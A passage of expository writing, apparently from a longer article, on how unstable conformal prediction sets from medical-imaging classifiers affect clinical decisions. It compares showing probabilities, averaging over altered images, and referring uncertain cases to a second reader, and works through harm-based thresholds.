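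If clinicians see two different sets, their response should depend on which class's score changed and by how much. In the earlier example, atelectasis left the set because its score fell from 0.12 to 0.10. This small change gives the clinician reason to distrust the sharp line between listed and unlisted diagnoses, but no new reason to doubt that effusion is the most likely one. A fall in effusion's score from 0.80 to 0.30 would cast doubt on the whole result. A clinician who sees only the sets cannot reliably tell these two situations apart.

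Instability harms decisions based on prediction sets more than decisions based on calibrated probabilities. Suppose an X-ray has scores of 0.90 for effusion and 0.10 for infiltrate, and the cut-off is 0.11. The set contains only effusion, so a doctor who follows the worst-case rule drains at once. After a slight rotation the scores are 0.88 and 0.12, infiltrate joins the set, and the doctor scans first. If the original scores are accurate, draining causes 190 units of harm per 100 patients and scanning causes 90, so a slight change in the X-ray's angle can lead the doctor to take a much worse action. A doctor using the probabilities would scan both times, because the effusion score is below 0.95 in both cases. That doctor's decision can also flip when the score crosses 0.95, but at that point the two actions are almost equally harmful.

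### Showing, averaging or referring

A hospital that knows its prediction sets are unstable could show the clinician how consistently each class appears. The program might run the image at ten slightly different angles and report that effusion was in all ten sets and atelectasis in six. Unlike an ordinary set, this would separate the firm members from the borderline ones. But a calibrated probability gives much the same information from a single run, and in Kalita and Singh's tests, agreement between altered copies added almost nothing beyond what the logit margin already provided. Listing every class that appears in any of the ten sets would also make the list longer.

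A simpler display would show probabilities next to the set and explain what to do when the result is ambiguous. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, describes a prototype with such a display. Under its guidance, an ambiguous set means that the measurements are inconclusive and the patient needs closer monitoring or further tests, not a change of treatment. Hu and colleagues similarly interpret a breast cancer case in which the set included triple-negative cancer and two other results, and they suggest that clinicians pursue the alternatives in parallel. Such advice reduces the damage from instability, because a borderline class then affects which test comes next rather than which drug the patient gets.

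Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image hides their disagreement from the clinician. It should make contradictory results rarer and can also improve the class scores. But steadier output may look more reliable than it is. In Babbar and colleagues' first experiment, trust rose by two points out of ten while accuracy stayed the same, and a program whose results never conflict could have a similar effect. A hospital that averages predictions should measure how often the averaged answer is right and how much the sets still change, and give clinicians those figures for cases like the one they are reading.

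Referral to a second reader is worthwhile when the image leaves real doubt and the extra reading costs less than a likely mistake. Suppose a second reading costs $r$ units of harm through delay and staff time, and settles the diagnosis. With $a$ and $b$ as before, the hospital should refer the patient whenever

$$\frac{r}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{a}.$$

Suppose a skin clinic counts a missed melanoma as 100 units of harm, an unnecessary removal as 10 and a second reading as 2. The clinic should then refer patients whose probability of melanoma is between 0.02 and 0.80 for a second reading, remove lesions above that range and send home patients below it. These three zones resemble those in the mammography study, with limits set by the harms. They depend on good calibration, especially at the low end. If the program displays 0.015 for patients of whom 4% have melanoma, the clinic sends them home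 at an expected harm of 4 units each, although a second reading would have reduced that to 2.

Some published systems accept single-class prediction sets and refer all other cases to a person. Mehrtens and colleagues call this an incorrect use of conformal prediction, since the guarantee does not cover single-class sets on their own. Cresswell and colleagues found that people working alone also did worse on the cases with larger sets, so a second reader may struggle with the same images as the network.

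Babbar and colleagues address this by training the system to refer images that a person is likely to get right. In tests with simulated human answers, referring 20% of CIFAR-100 images reduced the average RAPS set on the remaining images from 3.75 classes to 2.36. To keep the coverage guarantee for the remaining images, they removed the calibration images that the system would have referred. A hospital that refers patients with unstable sets would likewise have to test each calibration image for stability and set the threshold using only those that pass. If a fifth of the images fail, it would need 25% more labelled images to keep the same precision.

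The second reader should assess the image before seeing the program's output. Otherwise a confident mistake can influence both readers, as the experiment with entirely wrong sets suggests. The program also has to decline to answer when it is unsure. The scoring in RadLE 2.0 rewards this, but many models failed to do it.

Instability is probably a poor main criterion for referral, since low confidence was the better sign of an error on clean images. It may be most useful for catching faults in the image itself, such as the noise that made networks confidently wrong in Kalita and Singh's tests. A second reader would see the same damaged image, so the hospital should first check the scanner and retake the image where it can.
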